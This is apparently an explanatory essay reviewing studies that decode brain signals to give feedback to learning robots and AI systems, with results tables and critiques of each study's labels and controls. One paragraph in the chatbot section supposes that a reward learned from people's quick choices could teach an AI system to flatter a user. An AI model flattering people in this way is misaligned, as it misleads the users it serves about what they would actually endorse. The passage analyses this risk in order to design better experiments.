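The group's first paper, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues), appeared in June 2025. Twenty-five people aged 19 to 27 watched or controlled a robot arm placing a block, a spacecraft landing between flags, or a bird flying between pipes. While people watched, the researchers sometimes made the program start performing badly.

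The researchers based the labels on the program's performance, not on the participants' opinions of it. They labelled everything after the program began to fail as suboptimal, and measured how bad an action was by comparing it with the actions of ten near-optimal programs. Decoders did better than chance, but most transferred poorly to other people and tasks.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, November 2025) reports fuller results. It describes the same number of participants, the same ages and the same three tasks, so it is probably a second analysis of the same recordings, not an independent replication. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a decoder's flagged cases that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Where there are two numbers, they are the lowest and highest averages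 across the six combinations of task and condition (watching or controlling).

| Data used to train the decoder | Two levels of performance | Three levels of performance |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Several people's, including the person tested | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.51 |
| Only other people's | 0.44 to 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Other people's, plus a fifth of the tested person's | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.51 |
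| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The decoder therefore did about as well as guessing on a new person. People's brains may respond differently, but the scores within a person may also be too high. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 5 to 7 seconds that started every 1 to 2 seconds. Unless they kept all the windows from an episode in the same set, data may have leaked from training to test.

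Neither of these papers trained an agent on the signal. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues did so in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (July 2026), using recordings from 21 people who had watched or controlled the robot arm. They replayed the recorded episodes to a simulated robot as it learned and used the decoder's output to adjust its learning. In a control condition, the robot learned from the same episodes without the decoder.

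The robot succeeded more often when the decoder's output adjusted the robot's estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring. It improved modestly when the output determined which episodes it trained on most, and hardly at all when the output changed the reward itself. Adding random errors to the output reduced the gains, so the robot was evidently using the information in it.

That information may not have been a person's judgement, because the decoder had learned to reproduce labels based on near-optimal behaviour. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not reflect what participants thought. They don't say whether they kept the replayed recordings out of the decoder's training data. A useful control would be to train the robot on the original labels, with enough flipped at random to match the decoder's error rate. If the robot learned equally well,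 the brain recordings would have supplied only a noisy copy of labels the researchers already had.

None of the three papers compares the signal with participants' own judgments of how well the program was doing, although the July paper recommends comparisons with other kinds of human feedback. Researchers could easily have participants press a key when they thought the program had started to fail, then check whether the decoder followed the program's performance or the participant's opinion when the two differed.

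### A mistake is not a preference

An advantage of performance labels, as with assigned money values, is that the experimenter knows the right answer. But a person who will receive 9 dollars for a token has a reason to value it, whereas someone watching a spacecraft on a screen may not care whether it lands. Some participants in the Tufts study called watching the programs "boring".

Detecting that a robot has failed at its task also differs from detecting what a person wants it to do. If a robot drops the crisps it is bringing a woman, almost anyone watching would notice the mistake. If it delivers them but she would rather have had chocolate, it has done its task correctly, and a decoder trained on dropped snacks may detect nothing wrong. Even a strong neural response might only mean that she was surprised, and if so, an unexpectedly good snack should produce one too.

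*Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring a preference. A robot arm had to move around a wine glass, and people differ in how close they will let it pass. Thirteen volunteers held a joystick and released it when they thought the arm was about to hit something. The decoder learned to recognize the EEG around these releases. The robot then gave more weight to paths that produced a weak error signal, and inferred a path to suit each person.

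In the first experiment, eight volunteers corrected 60 of 224 movements before the robot adapted and 9 of 336 afterwards. The robot also learned different paths for different people, passing closer to the glass for one volunteer than for another. The settings it learned for each person were more like the ones that person had accepted earlier than the ones they had corrected.

The movements before adaptation had random settings and some hit the glass, so any sensible path would have reduced the number of corrections. To measure how much the personal adjustment mattered, the researchers could give each volunteer a path learned from somebody else and count the corrections again. They could also train a second robot directly on the joystick releases. If it did as well, people who can use a joystick would not need the EEG.

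The joystick was both the source of the labels and the criterion for judging the decoder. Batzianoulis and colleagues call it a reliable indicator of the ground truth. In one example, a volunteer let five movements pass without correction, but the decoder reported a probable error in two of them. The researchers say the varying scores indicate differences in how the volunteer judged the paths, but also that the two low scores were probably false alarms. She may have felt uneasy without bothering to let go of the joystick, or the decoder may have been wrong. Asking her after each movement how comfortable she had been would help distinguish these possibilities.

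In a control experiment, volunteers watched the arm while someone else held the joystick, then judged each movement afterwards. Their brain response to a bad path was similar, so the signal was not just a by-product of letting go. This supports using the decoder for people who cannot move their hands, even if it is no more accurate than a joystick, but these users would need another way to provide the labels.

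The mini-review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* covers 13 studies, all carried out in laboratories. In everyday life, a person may react to a phone call or a noise while a robot is moving, and a decoder could misclassify that reaction as a judgment of the robot.

### What a chatbot experiment would need to show

Donoso's proposal for "reinforcement learning from human brain" would use scarce brain recordings at selected steps in training large AI models. This would improve on ratings only if the recordings contained information about people's values that the ratings lack.

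Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment with bright packets to pairs of chatbot answers, using flattery in place of the packets. Each person would choose quickly between two answers, then later make an informed judgment of the same answers with the flattery removed. A useful decoder should predict that later judgment better than the quick choice does.

If the decoder had instead learned from her quick choices to score flattery highly, the AI system would learn to flatter her, just as it could from ordinary ratings. Smart and colleagues are concerned that preference data can reduce complex, culturally situated values to binary choices, and a better decoder would not resolve this. A reward decoded from the brain is still a single number, which doesn't show why she preferred an answer or whether other people would agree.

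### Using neuropsychology as a starting point

*AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) makes another proposal, which doesn't require a readout. It starts from the idea that an AI system should be uncertain about human values and learn about them by observing people's choices. The paper suggests that findings about the brain and emotions could give the system a more accurate initial picture of those values, so that it would need fewer examples and might do less harm while learning.

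Suppose a system is estimating whether a woman prefers chocolate or crisps, and she picks the one she prefers 80 per cent of the time. If the starting probability that she prefers chocolate is 50 per cent, seeing her choose chocolate twice raises it to 94 per cent. If it starts at 80 per cent, because most people similar to her prefer chocolate, one choice is enough to reach 94 per cent. If it starts at 20 per cent, one choice of chocolate raises it only to 50 per cent.

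This proposal therefore needs only better starting assumptions, not a brain signal more accurate than behaviour. Researchers can test the assumptions by checking whether a system that uses them learns to predict new choices from fewer examples. The circularity argument doesn't undermine this test, because the system is supposed to learn from choices.

For the same reason, a good starting assumption won't protect the system from a systematic error. If the woman prefers chocolate but a bright packet makes her take crisps twice, a system that began 80 per cent sure of chocolate will end up 80 per cent sure of crisps. It would do better if it also began with evidence about how bright packets affect people's choices.

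Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest dividing human values into three parts. The first is the reward systems that all mammals share, such as those for play, fear and care. The second is specifically human versions of these, such as storytelling and giving gifts. The third is what people have added through deliberation and culture. An AI system might start with this outline and fill in the details by watching and interacting with people.

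The outline relies on psychology and neuroscience, and Sarma and colleagues worry that many findings in these fields do not hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments. They want a joint effort to identify and replicate the most important ones. Researchers also disagree about the first part of the outline. Some think humans inherited their basic emotions from earlier mammals, while others, including the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, argue that people largely construct emotions through social experience. If Barrett is right, a system that started from a fixed list of mammalian emotions might need more examples, not fewer, to learn what a particular person values.
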